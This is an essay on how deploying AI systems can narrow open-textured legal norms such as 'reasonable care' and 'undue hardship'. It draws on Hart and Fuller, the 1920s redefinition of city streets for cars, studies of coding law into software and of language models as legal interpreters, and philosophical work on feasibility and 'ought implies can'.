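# How deploying AI erodes the norms it was meant to follow

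## Open-textured norms and the loop that narrows them

Norm erosion is a narrowing of what a legal or professional norm requires that results from what a deployed system can do and defeats part of the norm's purpose. Norms with open wording are the most vulnerable. Drivers must take "reasonable" care, commanders must avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and companies must keep personal data "accurate", and somebody has to judge what each word requires in a given case. If an organisation hands that work to an AI system that can do only part of it, the organisation has a reason to prefer a narrower reading of the word. If courts or regulators accept that reading, more systems of the same kind become lawful to use. This can happen without AI, and something very similar happened with motor cars in American cities in the 1920s.

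### Why norms have open wording

A norm is open-textured when its words leave some applications unsettled. The usual example is a rule forbidding vehicles in a park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core and the doubtful ones the penumbra. He argued that deduction cannot settle the penumbra because facts do not come already classified, so someone "must take the responsibility of deciding". The idea of open texture goes back to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who thought that all language had this property, as Thornton explains in *Closing In on Open Texture*.

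Lon Fuller, replying to Hart, thought that even the core was less settled than it looked. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells his counterexample, in which a group of patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, yet it is hard to believe that the rule's makers wanted to keep it out. Hart thought people should turn to a rule's purpose when its words didn't settle a case, while Fuller thought they needed the purpose from the start. On either view, people have to know what a norm is for to tell whether a reading of it is too narrow.

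In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained why lawmakers should not want to remove the doubt with longer and more exact rules. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not yet decided what they want in the unforeseen cases. Until a child turns up at the gate with an electric toy car, nobody has had to choose between the quiet of the park and the child's pleasure. A definition written beforehand would settle the matter "in the dark". So legislatures require a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work and let an agency fill in the details industry by industry, or they require reasonable care and let courts correct people afterwards.

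On Hart's account, the standard of reasonable care aims at precautions that avert substantial harm, but only where the burden does not sacrifice too much of other respectable interests. The standard therefore allows a company to object that a precaution is too burdensome, which is part of why such objections can be persuasive. They have limits, however, because Hart also held that even very general standards have plain cases that no one reading them honestly could dispute.

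Lawyers call an exact norm a rule and an open one a standard. A 65 mph speed limit, an example from Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000), is a rule, because a driver going 66 has broken it whatever the circumstances. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) found that rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Anyone who makes a million decisions a day under a standard has to interpret it a million times, and so has an obvious interest in reducing that cost.

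The easy substitute is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system uses in place of what the norm is about. Hart described the human version in 1958. A judge thinks of an ordinary car, picks out three features (it runs on land, carries a person, propels itself) and treats them as the whole meaning of "vehicle". The judge then bans the electric toy and admits the bicycle, regardless of the rule's purpose. In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) calls the same difficulty in tasks given to AI systems "normative open texture" and attributes it to the task rather than the model.

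The deployer is the person or body that puts an AI system to use and owes the duty in question. An excuse is a finding that a breach deserves no blame in the particular case. If a car rolls into the park because its brakes failed through no fault of the driver, a court may excuse the driver, but the ban on cars in the park still applies.

### The loop in five steps

Take a company that runs driverless cars and owes reasonable care to everyone on the road.

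1. An open norm applies. Reasonable care covers a person who crosses in the middle of a block as well as one who uses a marked crossing. Lawmakers could break the loop here by fixing the most important part of the duty as a rule before anyone has a product to defend. They would pay the price Hart described, of deciding some cases blind.

2. The company deploys a system that meets only part of the norm. Its cars recognise people well at marked crossings and less well elsewhere. The loop stops if the company confines the cars to places where they meet the whole duty, or keeps a human driver aboard to cover the rest.

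3. The company, or someone speaking for it, calls the shortfall technically unavoidable. This is the infeasibility argument, that a norm should require less because a system cannot comply with it. A regulator can answer by asking what exactly is impossible. Perhaps no car could have avoided the collision. Perhaps this car could have, at half the speed, in which case the company's own choices created the infeasibility.

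4. A court, an agency or a legislature reads or rewrites the norm to fit. Reasonable care now means care toward people at marked crossings. A court could instead excuse the single accident, or find a breach and order damages. A legislature could also change the norm openly after asking whether the new version protects people at least as well, and that would be a justified revision.

5. The new reading licenses wider deployment. More cars go out, and the next shortfall starts from the lower norm. An expiry date on the new reading would help, as would a continuing count of the injuries that the old one was there to prevent. Both work better early, before cities and companies have built around the change.

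At every step in the sequence, an identifiable person makes a decision and could make a different one. The steps are linked because each decision looks more sensible once people take the previous one for granted.

### How American streets passed to the car

Historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) describes the American city street of 1920 as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct other people. That is an open-textured norm, and it favoured people on foot. Children played in the roadway. Most judges defended pedestrians' right to use it, and one in Illinois struck down a city rule requiring them to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. In 1906, the median state speed limit for cities was only ten miles an hour.

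Cars fitted this norm badly, because people bought them to go faster than a horse could. "Used as intended, the car was a misuser of streets," Norton writes. Traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

There was a device that could make the car fit existing norms, a governor that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. In 1923 more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring one in every car. Local car interests organised against it, and the proposal lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. The opponents had raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, compared with the supporters' $1,392.66, which all came from one manufacturer who had once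 struck a small boy with his car. Opponents warned that the ordinance would cut the city off from trade. They also fairly pointed out that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill faster than the limit.

The episode shows that the car's inability to keep to the old norm was largely a matter of choice, since a governor would have slowed it, though imperfectly and by sacrificing the speed that sold it. But voters rejected the governor by more than six to one, and the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council opposed it alongside the Chamber of Commerce. The decision was so public that it would be odd to call it erosion by stealth. Still, voters were asked only about a device, not about whether pedestrians should give up the roadway.

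That change came by other routes. The industry, which called itself "motordom", learned from the vote that it had to change what people thought a street was for. It promoted the word "jaywalker", a "jay" being a country bumpkin who did not know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed pedestrians cards explaining that cutting corners had been permissible when horses drew the traffic, but that "conditions have changed!" The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce set up an accident news service. Newspapers filled in its blank forms, and it sent back statistics on who was to blame. Before the first forms had come back, George Graham, the car manufacturer behind the scheme, announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents.

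Los Angeles formally rewrote the rules of the street in an ordinance that took effect in January 1925. A traffic commission dominated by car interests had hired a doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft it. McClintock told the press that the old common-law rule of equal rights in all parts of the roadway "must give way before the requirements ...". Downtown pedestrians had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to stop traffic, but they didn't use this right because, as the *Los Angeles Times* noted, no pedestrian believed the cars would stop. The code became a model for cities across the country. Once the street had been redefined as a motor thoroughfare, engineers could build urban highways for motor speeds.

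This history contains all five steps, though Norton does not set it out this way and other historians tell it differently. Scott Bottles, whom Norton cites, concluded that the public of Los Angeles simply decided to make room for cars. Both accounts are probably partly true, since a campaign for cars works best on people who already want to drive. Norton's strongest evidence shows that motordom worked to discredit the old norm before the law changed.

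### Pedestrians and self-driving cars

Norton's history became relevant again in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across an Arizona street at night, away from any marked crossing. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software discounted the data as a probable false alarm. Some months later, a reporter for The Verge asked Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher with an interest in the self-driving company Drive.AI, whether such cars could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reproduces the passage. The phrase "training bystanders to anticipate self-driving behavior" is the reporter's paraphrase of Ng. Ng's quoted words are milder: "we should partner with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate".

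Brooks wrote that he hoped Ng had not said this, and addressed his reply to an invented "Professor Confused". He argued that self-driving cars were supposed to end traffic deaths on the roads as they are. If changing everybody's behaviour was an option, the government could begin that same day by asking drivers not to drink, and people could prevent the 35,000 deaths on American roads each year without any new cars.

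There is little doubt about the attribution, because the Los Angeles Times (2018) soon quoted Ng directly to the same effect: "Please be lawful and please be considerate." Ng argued that people have always adapted to new transport, for example by learning not to stand on railway tracks and to drive carefully behind school buses. Brad Templeton, in *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, accepts that some adapting is natural but insists that the cars have an absolute duty not to put pedestrians at more risk than human drivers do. The psychologist Gary Marcus was more critical, telling the newspaper that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts" and that if safety required keeping people and machines apart, trains already existed.

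Software detects people more easily at crossings with painted lines and lights, so a marked crossing works as a proxy for the presence of a pedestrian. But Streetsblog USA's *If Self-Driving Cars Can't Detect Jaywalkers, They Shouldn't Be on the Roads* (2018) pointed out that every intersection is legally a crosswalk, marked or not. Asking pedestrians to cross only at marked crossings would therefore go beyond asking them to be "lawful".

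This example of the loop is incomplete. Ng proposed a change in how people behave, but nothing in the exchange shows a court or legislature acting on it. Uber and Waymo told the newspaper that they meant to build cars that could handle the world as it is. Self-driving cars might even give pedestrians more freedom. Adam Millard-Ball, whose research UC Santa Cruz publicised, predicted that cars which reliably yield would give pedestrians an advantage, because people who know a car will stop can step out in front of it.

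### Non-compliance, lax enforcement and legal lag

People often break norms without narrowing them. In 1917 Cincinnati limited cars to 8 miles an hour in the business district, and motorists generally ignored the limit, but they were still clearly breaking it. Disobedience becomes part of the loop that narrows a norm only when someone offers it as proof that the norm demands too much.

Weak enforcement also leaves the norm unchanged. When Kansas City police tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, some women hit them with parasols, and the police eased off. In Washington, a judge found 45 jaywalkers guilty but released them on condition that they join a "Careful Walkers' Club". A new police chief or a sterner judge could have reversed either policy quickly. To reverse the Los Angeles code, the city would have needed a new ordinance, and the public would have had to stop thinking of the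 street as a place for cars.

Legal lag is harder to separate from the loop. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) sorts the doubts that new technology raises into three kinds, about whether existing law applies, whether it still achieves its aims, and which institution has the authority to decide. In all three, a legal question is still undecided. The loop begins with a norm that already covers the case, such as the duty of care toward a woman wheeling a bicycle across a road, and ends with a decision to make it cover less. A deployer has a strong incentive to present such a norm as a gap in the law, because filling a gap sounds more like progress than lowering a duty does. Crootof and Ard add that a permissive or precautionary approach shifts the burden of getting rules made between the people who profit from a technology and the people it harms, and that each group's size, concentration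 and political power affect whether anyone corrects an early mistake. Pedestrians in the 1920s were a large but scattered group, with no trade association to send accident forms to the newspapers.

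## What is lost when a standard is turned into something a machine can apply

Conventional software cannot directly apply a standard like "reasonable care". Someone first has to choose a measurable proxy for it, set a threshold, define the exceptions and decide who handles the remaining cases. Any of these choices can narrow the norm, and the people who make them are often programmers with no authority to change the law. Developers can avoid much of this work by giving a language model the standard in words, but these models have their own weaknesses, which experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure.

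### From "undue hardship" to the poverty line

For *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues recorded fifteen small teams turning an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a law student, and nine had only computer scientists. The excerpt covers three kinds of debt that normally survive bankruptcy: debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans. But a court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. Judges in most of the country apply a three-part test. The debtor must show that repayment would rule out even a "minimal" standard of living, that this is likely to last, and that he or she has tried in good faith to repay. Judges in two federal circuits weigh all the circumstances instead, which is more lenient.

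The first step is to choose a proxy. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, since a program can easily compare a user's income with a published figure. But judges look at more than income. Two families with the same income may have very different unavoidable expenses, and the proxy treats them alike. One law student explained that users would not understand the courts' wording and that "we won't be able to code it". This is the infeasibility argument, made in a design session long before any court or regulator could have considered it. Facebook made similar substitutions when it moved from standards to rules for its moderators, as do proposals to quantify proportionality in war.

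Someone must also choose a threshold, and because any threshold will put some people on the wrong side, that person is deciding which mistakes are worse. One threshold was the poverty line, about $30,000 for a household of four, but courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. Another team's tool included a question about whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", but courts let debtors keep some small comfort, such as a television or a pet.

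Five of the six teams with a law student ended up with tests stricter than the judges' because they thought strict wording gave cleaner categories. But a generous threshold, such as twice the poverty line, is just as easy to code. The limits of software explain why these teams wanted a number, but not why the number was so low. Escher and colleagues leave open whether translating law into code generally makes it harsher or whether this statute was a special case.

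Exceptions can disappear. One programmer, working alone, left out undue hardship, so the tool treated every student loan as permanent. Other teams lost the exception through the order of their questions. In some tools, a user who reported owing child support got an answer about that debt and never reached the questions about student loans, although a person can owe both and courts consider each debt separately. Thirteen of the fifteen tools had a similar structural error, in a part of the statute on which courts do not disagree. Having a law student on the team made little difference. Five of the six tools built by those teams had the wrong structure, as did eight of the other nine. Several of the law students had explained the law correctly but gave their partners incomplete flowcharts and outlines. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool.

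The last step is to decide who handles the parts of the standard left out of the program. Six of the nine computer-science teams displayed the phrase "undue hardship" and left users to judge whether it applied to them. One mixed team referred users to a lawyer because its law student didn't believe any program could represent the phrase faithfully. The researchers also asked participants whether they would let a busy court use their tool to decide cases, with clerks who had no legal training recording its output as the official result. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, and none of the six law students did.

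The participants were students with at most five hours to work, and Escher and colleagues warn against generalising to companies with large budgets and years of experience. Still, the study gives a good picture of who makes the decisions. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019) argues that automating law moves personal responsibility for legal judgments from judges, regulators and lawyers to the people who write the code. In this experiment, most of those people did not know they had made a legal judgment. None of the nine computer-science teams recognised "undue hardship" as an ambiguous term.

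### Automating a speed limit

A speed limit looks much easier to automate, since it is already a rule with a number in it. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this by asking 52 programmers to automate its enforcement. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The researchers also supplied a second dataset with realistic speed limits for the route.

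One group of programmers was told to implement the letter of the law, and another to implement its intent. Others worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, gives the results for the first two groups, which had the same drive to assess:

| Instruction | Average number of tickets | Standard deviation |
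|---|---|---|
| Letter of the law | 498.33 | 453.42 |
| Intent of the law | 1.50 | 5.68 |

Programs within the same group differed widely in how many tickets they issued. In the "letter" group, the standard deviation was almost as large as the average. In the "intent" group, it was nearly four times the average, and since no program can issue fewer than zero tickets, most must have issued very few while a small number issued many more. Across the whole experiment, the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

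The variation within each group is better evidence than the famous gap between the groups that the rule was unclear. Programmers in the same group had the same data and instruction, while the gap arose partly because the instructions pushed the groups in opposite directions.

According to Crootof, the programmers differed mainly on whether to ticket drivers slightly over the limit, how far to favour the driver when allowing for sensor error, whether to count a cluster of readings above the limit as one violation or several, and whether to leave a minimum time between tickets. The choice of how to count a cluster can by itself turn one ticket into hundreds. An officer with a radar gun seldom faces that choice, because the officer takes a reading and stops the car. Until a machine could record every moment of speeding, lawmakers had little reason to say how many offences a driver commits by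 speeding continuously for five minutes.

The data also showed the car going over the limit on hills, even though the driver had set the cruise control exactly at the limit. A strictly literal program handles this case badly. Police would have ignored it, because they usually leave a margin of five to ten miles an hour. Hartzog told Ars Technica that the law gives people "wiggle room in the area of discretion after the fact", whereas the designers of an automated system have to settle everything in advance.

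Even a simple rule can depend on unwritten habits of enforcement, which are lost unless someone programs them. Losing them made the speed limit harsher, whereas the bankruptcy tools gave debtors less protection than the courts do. The experiment does not show that speed limits are impossible to automate. Its designers thought that legislatures or police could limit the variation by writing a software specification and testing programs rigorously. This would also leave the choices to people with some authority to make them.

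### Giving the standard to a language model

A developer who uses a language model can give it the courts' own test instead of the poverty line, along with the debtor's account of illness, rent and failed job applications, and ask whether repayment would be an undue hardship. Details that no programmer foresaw can then affect the answer, which removes much of the old difficulty. Some judges have already experimented with this approach. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, as the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts. He found the answer helpful, although the case was decided on other grounds.

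*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that such a query assumes both that the term has one correct meaning and that a capable model can reliably supply it. Most critics attack the second assumption, but the first is more important for open-textured norms, because in Hart's penumbra there may be no correct answer until somebody with authority decides.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco tested how models handle the word "reasonable". They put 25 questions to 26 models, 20 times each, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, or how many weeks police may track a suspect's car without a warrant. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal one. The models came fairly close to the average human answer, despite the vagueness of the concept. But their answers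 varied much less than people's did, and they occasionally treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and corporations, and to match the views of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated.

A tilt toward corporations matters here because the deployer whose duty is in question is often a corporation. The study is less informative about context. Its questions gave hardly any facts and required only a number as an answer, so both the people and the models had to convert a standard into a threshold.

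Experiments with full cases give a better view of how models treat circumstances. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, although Posner described the effect of sympathy on them as marginal in an April 2026 lecture.

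Posner also described a follow-up on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner was uneasy about this apparent strength. He said that law students also tend to apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

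Perhaps nothing was lost in these two experiments. A judge should arguably disregard a defendant's likeability in a war crimes appeal, in which case the model did better than the judges. The result is more worrying for a norm like undue hardship, where the law tells the judge to consider a person's circumstances. A decision-maker who ignored them would misapply the norm.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash balance legal rules and justice with how laypeople, lawyers and judges do, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. People took both into account. Justice had almost no influence on the models' decisions when they were told to follow the law, and legal rules had almost none when they were told to decide by justice. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy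 for the litigants or to predict what a judge would do.

All three models have since been superseded, but if this holds for newer ones, a deployer can change how a system applies a norm with one line in its instructions. That line plays the same role as the choice of threshold in the bankruptcy tools, and it is at least as easy to miss. The models' rigidity may come partly from instructions that named only one of the two considerations, and a developer who wants both weighed can ask for both.

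Other evidence favours the models. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (*Justice Quarterly*, 2026) compared criminal sentences chosen by models with those of human judges. Every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper treats this as a sign of greater accuracy, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. It certainly indicates less random variation, and a defendant has good reason to want a sentence that doesn't depend on which judge is sitting. But the average also contains any bias that the judges share, and a model can reproduce that bias precisely.

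### When the wording or the model changes

The studies so far make models look more consistent than people, but others have found them unstable. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) drew 500 hard questions from real cases. Each included the facts, competing arguments and two parties, one of whom should win. The researchers asked each model the same question several times, with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes changed their answer about which party should win. Those models are old, and current ones may well be more consistent.

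Repeating the same words is also the easiest test of consistency. In practice, two claimants with the same problem will describe it differently. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested this with 138 items based on real insurance contracts, each ending in a yes-or-no question about whether the policy covered somebody. The researchers wrote nine variants of each question and checked whether a model's answer stayed the same despite the minor changes, and whether it matched people's answers from an earlier study. They concluded that pretraining on huge quantities of text is not enough to prepare models to judge ordinary meaning.

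In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Stein and colleagues (2026) were harsher about the experiments that scholars had used to promote models as legal interpreters, calling the results "brittle and frequently arbitrary". They distinguish a method's reliability, meaning whether it gives reproducible answers, from whether it measures what a court needs to know. A perfectly reliable model could still fail to measure that.

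These findings can be reconciled with the earlier ones. A model can give nearly the same answer every time to one wording of a question, and a different but equally consistent answer to another wording. Experiments that hold the wording fixed will then find very little noise, but a claimant who chose the wrong phrase would still lose a case that a neighbour had won.

The choice of model can matter even more than the wording. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) gave several models the same cases of "efficient breach", in which a company could gain by breaking a contract and paying for the damage. One model recommended breaking the contract 3.9 per cent of the time, and another did so every time. Telling a model to "act as an attorney" made some model families more likely to recommend breach and others less likely. Rizner and Krzus conclude that choosing a model is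 itself a legal judgment. They recommend that lawyers disclose their models and prompts, and that parties who expect AI to help settle a dispute consider naming a "model of record" in advance.

Agreement between models can also be a problem. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. People and models agreed where the grading rules were explicit. Where the rules didn't settle a point, two examiners read them one way and the third another, and both readings were coherent. Twenty-two models graded in or near the majority's range, and only one came close to the third examiner's reading, though not consistently. Three examiners are too few to show how Thai lawyers in general would divide. But according to the study, anyone who selects a model for its agreement with a human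 panel also selects the majority's reading, whatever the size of the panel. In a court, the third examiner's view might have become a dissent that later judges could adopt, but if the same model graded every paper, nobody would learn that this view existed.

### Guarantees, reasons and corrections

Software used to be almost unable to take a debtor's circumstances into account. Whether it does so now depends much more on which model the deployer chooses and how they instruct it. But it is now harder to guarantee what the system will do, explain why it did it, and undo a mistake.

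The bankruptcy tools were bad, but their behavior was easier to guarantee. One of the programmers remarked that the finished tool had four yes-or-no questions and about ten possible outcomes, so a lawyer could check every one. Lawyers can't do the same for a chatbot, because they can't check every account of hardship that a debtor might type. A deployer can test a sample and report an error rate, which may be lower than a tired judge's, but this gives weaker assurance than a complete check. The studies of rewording suggest that testers need to vary the language as well as the facts.

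Models readily produce reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may have little to do with the result. Posner objects that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". Human judges' thinking is also hard to see, as Crootof acknowledges, but judges have to give reasons, and this requirement can change what they decide. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on the models' responses, in contrast to people's. If so, a model's written justification is weaker evidence than a judge's that the considerations it lists were weighed.

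Corrections are the least studied of the three. If a court ruled that the poverty line was too strict a test of hardship, a programmer could find the figure in the code and replace it. A language model may contain no such figure. The deployer can rewrite the instructions quickly, but Katz and Zamir's results suggest that a new instruction can change decisions much more than anyone intended, so the deployer would have to test the system again. Removing what a model has learned from particular training data, known as machine unlearning, is harder still.

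This probably changes which norms are most at risk. A benefits agency can no longer argue so easily that software can't take a claimant's illness into account. It can argue instead that nobody can establish whether the illness affected the decision, and ask for a looser duty to give reasons.

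## When inability to comply is a good reason to change a norm

When a benefits agency asks for a looser duty to give reasons because nobody can establish what led its software to a decision, its argument has four steps.

1. The norm requires X. The agency must tell each claimant why it refused the claim.
2. This system cannot do X. The model writes plausible reasons, but nobody can show that they had anything to do with the refusal.
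3. A norm that is impossible to meet should not bind.
4. So the norm should require only what the system can do. Any plausible letter will count as giving reasons.

The third step of this infeasibility argument has respectable support, and sometimes the whole argument succeeds. More often it fails, because the second step covers only what one system cannot do, and the third applies only to what is impossible for anyone who owes the duty.

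The first step needs care because any norm looks impossible to follow if someone overstates it. Reasonable care has never meant avoiding every collision, so proving that no car could do that doesn't show that a car company can't comply. The duty to give reasons is less clear. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), a thought experiment about software that writes judicial opinions, Eugene Volokh asks an AI judge only for reasons that support its decision, and deliberately doesn't ask why it reached that decision. If the duty requires only supporting reasons, the agency may already comply. But suppose the model refused a claim because it misread the claimant's rent, then sent her a letter that justified the refusal by her savings. If the duty exists so that claimants can find mistakes and appeal, the letter doesn't fulfill it, even if her savings are a good reason to refuse the claim.

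### Ought implies can

The third step relies on the principle philosophers call "ought implies can". In its usual form, given in *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith 2012), a person has no obligation to do something if she lacks either the ability or the opportunity to do it.

Fuller thought law had to respect the same limit. In *The Morality of Law* (excerpted in the Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"*), he argued that governing people by rules means treating them as responsible agents, who can understand rules, follow them and answer for their failures. He wrote that ordering someone to do the impossible shows "indifference to his powers of self-determination".

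That is a strong reason, but it concerns people, and it is the agency, not the software, that owes claimants reasons. Holding the agency's officials to this duty doesn't insult them if they can have a caseworker decide the claim and write the letter.

### What "cannot" leaves out

To find out whether a duty is impossible, someone has to look at everything the person who owes it could do. For Lawford-Smith, an outcome is feasible if at least one agent, either a person or an organised group, has an available action with some chance of producing it. One person cannot pick a whole vineyard before the grapes spoil, but a fruit-pickers' union with nothing else to do can. Feasibility also comes in degrees, which Lawford-Smith measures by the best action available:

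SF(O) = P(O | max A)

SF(O) is the feasibility of an outcome O. The right-hand side is the probability of O if an agent takes the action A that makes O most likely. Suppose the agency's model gives accurate reasons in 40 per cent of cases and caseworkers would give them in 95 per cent. The feasibility of accurate reasons is then 95 per cent. The infeasibility argument is based on the 40 per cent figure, which covers only the action the agency has already chosen.

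The option deployers most often leave out is not deploying. A company whose cars cannot detect people away from crossings can keep the cars off the road and injure nobody. Not deploying works well for duties not to harm, but duties to provide something are harder. An agency that must decide claims still has to decide them after it switches off the software, so it has to go back to caseworkers, who may take months.

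Caseworkers also cost money. That is a real objection but a different one, because an outcome can be feasible and still not be worth the expense. Companies may well conflate the two. Dickinson reports in *Law Proofing the Future* that small social networks found it "impossible or prohibitively expensive" to comply with a Mississippi law on verifying users' ages. Mastodon said it didn't have the means, and Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Leaving was a way to comply, though not a good result for Bluesky's users there. Dickinson's concern that such laws entrench large companies is a fair reason to reconsider them, but a legislature would have to weigh it against whatever the law does for children, and calling compliance impossible avoids that comparison.

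Many open norms, such as reasonable care, already take cost into account. If a company argues that a precaution is too burdensome to be reasonable, and then asks for a lower standard because of the same burden, it is counting the burden twice.

A deployer's best reply is that its budget is limited. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) discusses an objection from the political theorist David Wiens, who argues that two goals may each be feasible alone but impossible together because they draw on the same resources. The agency might be able to give every claimant accurate reasons, or to decide every claim within a month, but not both. Silva answers that people should assess one goal at a time. Someone who wonders whether she can bake a cake on Sunday need not work out whether she could cook all her favourite dishes that day. But Silva accepts that combinations matter once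 people have to decide what to do. That seems right, and it changes what the agency has to show. Its two duties conflict, and buying software that meets only one of them does not settle which should give way, because somebody with authority over both has to decide that.

Sometimes "cannot" means "will not". *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011) accepts "ought implies can" for the sake of argument and asks what follows if people are unable to bring themselves to do what is right. On Estlund's test, people are able to do whatever they would tend to succeed at if they tried and did not give up. In one example, some men cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Anyone planning the meeting may have to take that into account, but the men still have a duty not to discriminate.

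In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) objects that someone with a severe phobia of spiders may be unable to decide to brush one away, even to protect a friend. But Gilabert thinks selfishness makes an action hard rather than impossible. So on both views, a company that could slow its cars down but refuses because slow rides sell badly is able to comply.

Inability can also be temporary. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat the limits of logic and nature as hard constraints, and economic, institutional and cultural limits as soft ones. Soft constraints only make success less likely, and people can often weaken them. Even some hard constraints are temporary, since a person who cannot speak Portuguese today can enrol in a class. Many limits of AI systems have also been temporary, which is a reason not to rewrite a norm around the current model. Gilabert also argues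 that people who cannot yet do what justice demands may have "dynamic duties" to become able to do it. Narrowing a norm removes the deployer's reason to improve, whereas technology-forcing laws create one by demanding more than current products can do.

### Excuses and fallback rules

Even a real and lasting inability does not justify the fourth step, because a court can excuse the breach instead. If a fire that the agency could not have prevented destroys its records, the agency still owes reasons for its next decision.

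A regulator may still want a weaker rule because it expects companies to break the norm anyway. Philosophers discuss this problem through Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate. He has a duty to accept a book review and write it, but if he accepts, he will put it off forever. Many people conclude that he should decline. Estlund's *Precis of Utopophobia* classes the duty to decline as "concessive", meaning that it arises only because the professor will violate his full duty to accept and write the review.

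In the same way, a city that expects driverless cars to keep failing to detect people outside marked crossings might order the cars to slow to 15 miles an hour there. The order could save lives, but it would exist only because the cars fall short of reasonable care. If a slowed car still hit someone, the company could not cite the order as proof of reasonable care. The order should also lapse once cars can detect people everywhere. After some years, though, officials might forget why the city made the order and treat obeying it as all that reasonable care requires.

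### When the deployer caused the problem

Contract law has long dealt with people who make themselves unable to perform a contract. Under the doctrine of frustration, a contract ends if a later event makes it impossible to perform. In *Maritime National Fish Ltd v Ocean Trawlers Ltd* (1935), a company had chartered a trawler, the *St. Cuthbert*, that could fish only with an otter trawl, a type of net that required a licence. The company wanted licences for five ships, but the Canadian government would grant only three. The company chose three other ships, then claimed the charter was frustrated because it could no longer lawfully fish with the *St. Cuthbert*.

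The lower court had rejected the claim for two reasons. The company had taken the risk of not getting a licence by leaving a protective clause out of the contract, and any frustration of the contract resulted from its own deliberate choice of which ships to license. On appeal, the Privy Council in London held in *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* that this choice was enough to defeat the claim, even though the company had not caused the shortage of licences. A deployer is often in a similar position. It does not control what AI can do in a given year, but it chooses which system to use, how fast to run it and on how many cases.

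A party that played some part in events can sometimes still succeed in the claim. In *Bank Line Ltd v Arthur Capel and Co* (1918), the Admiralty asked some shipowners for a vessel. They named three and said which they would prefer to give up. The Admiralty took that ship, which was already under charter. The House of Lords accepted that the requisition had destroyed the charter, although Lord Sumner added that frustration must arise "without blame or fault on either side". The Privy Council later said the case was very different in principle from that of the *St. Cuthbert*, which nobody had requisitioned.

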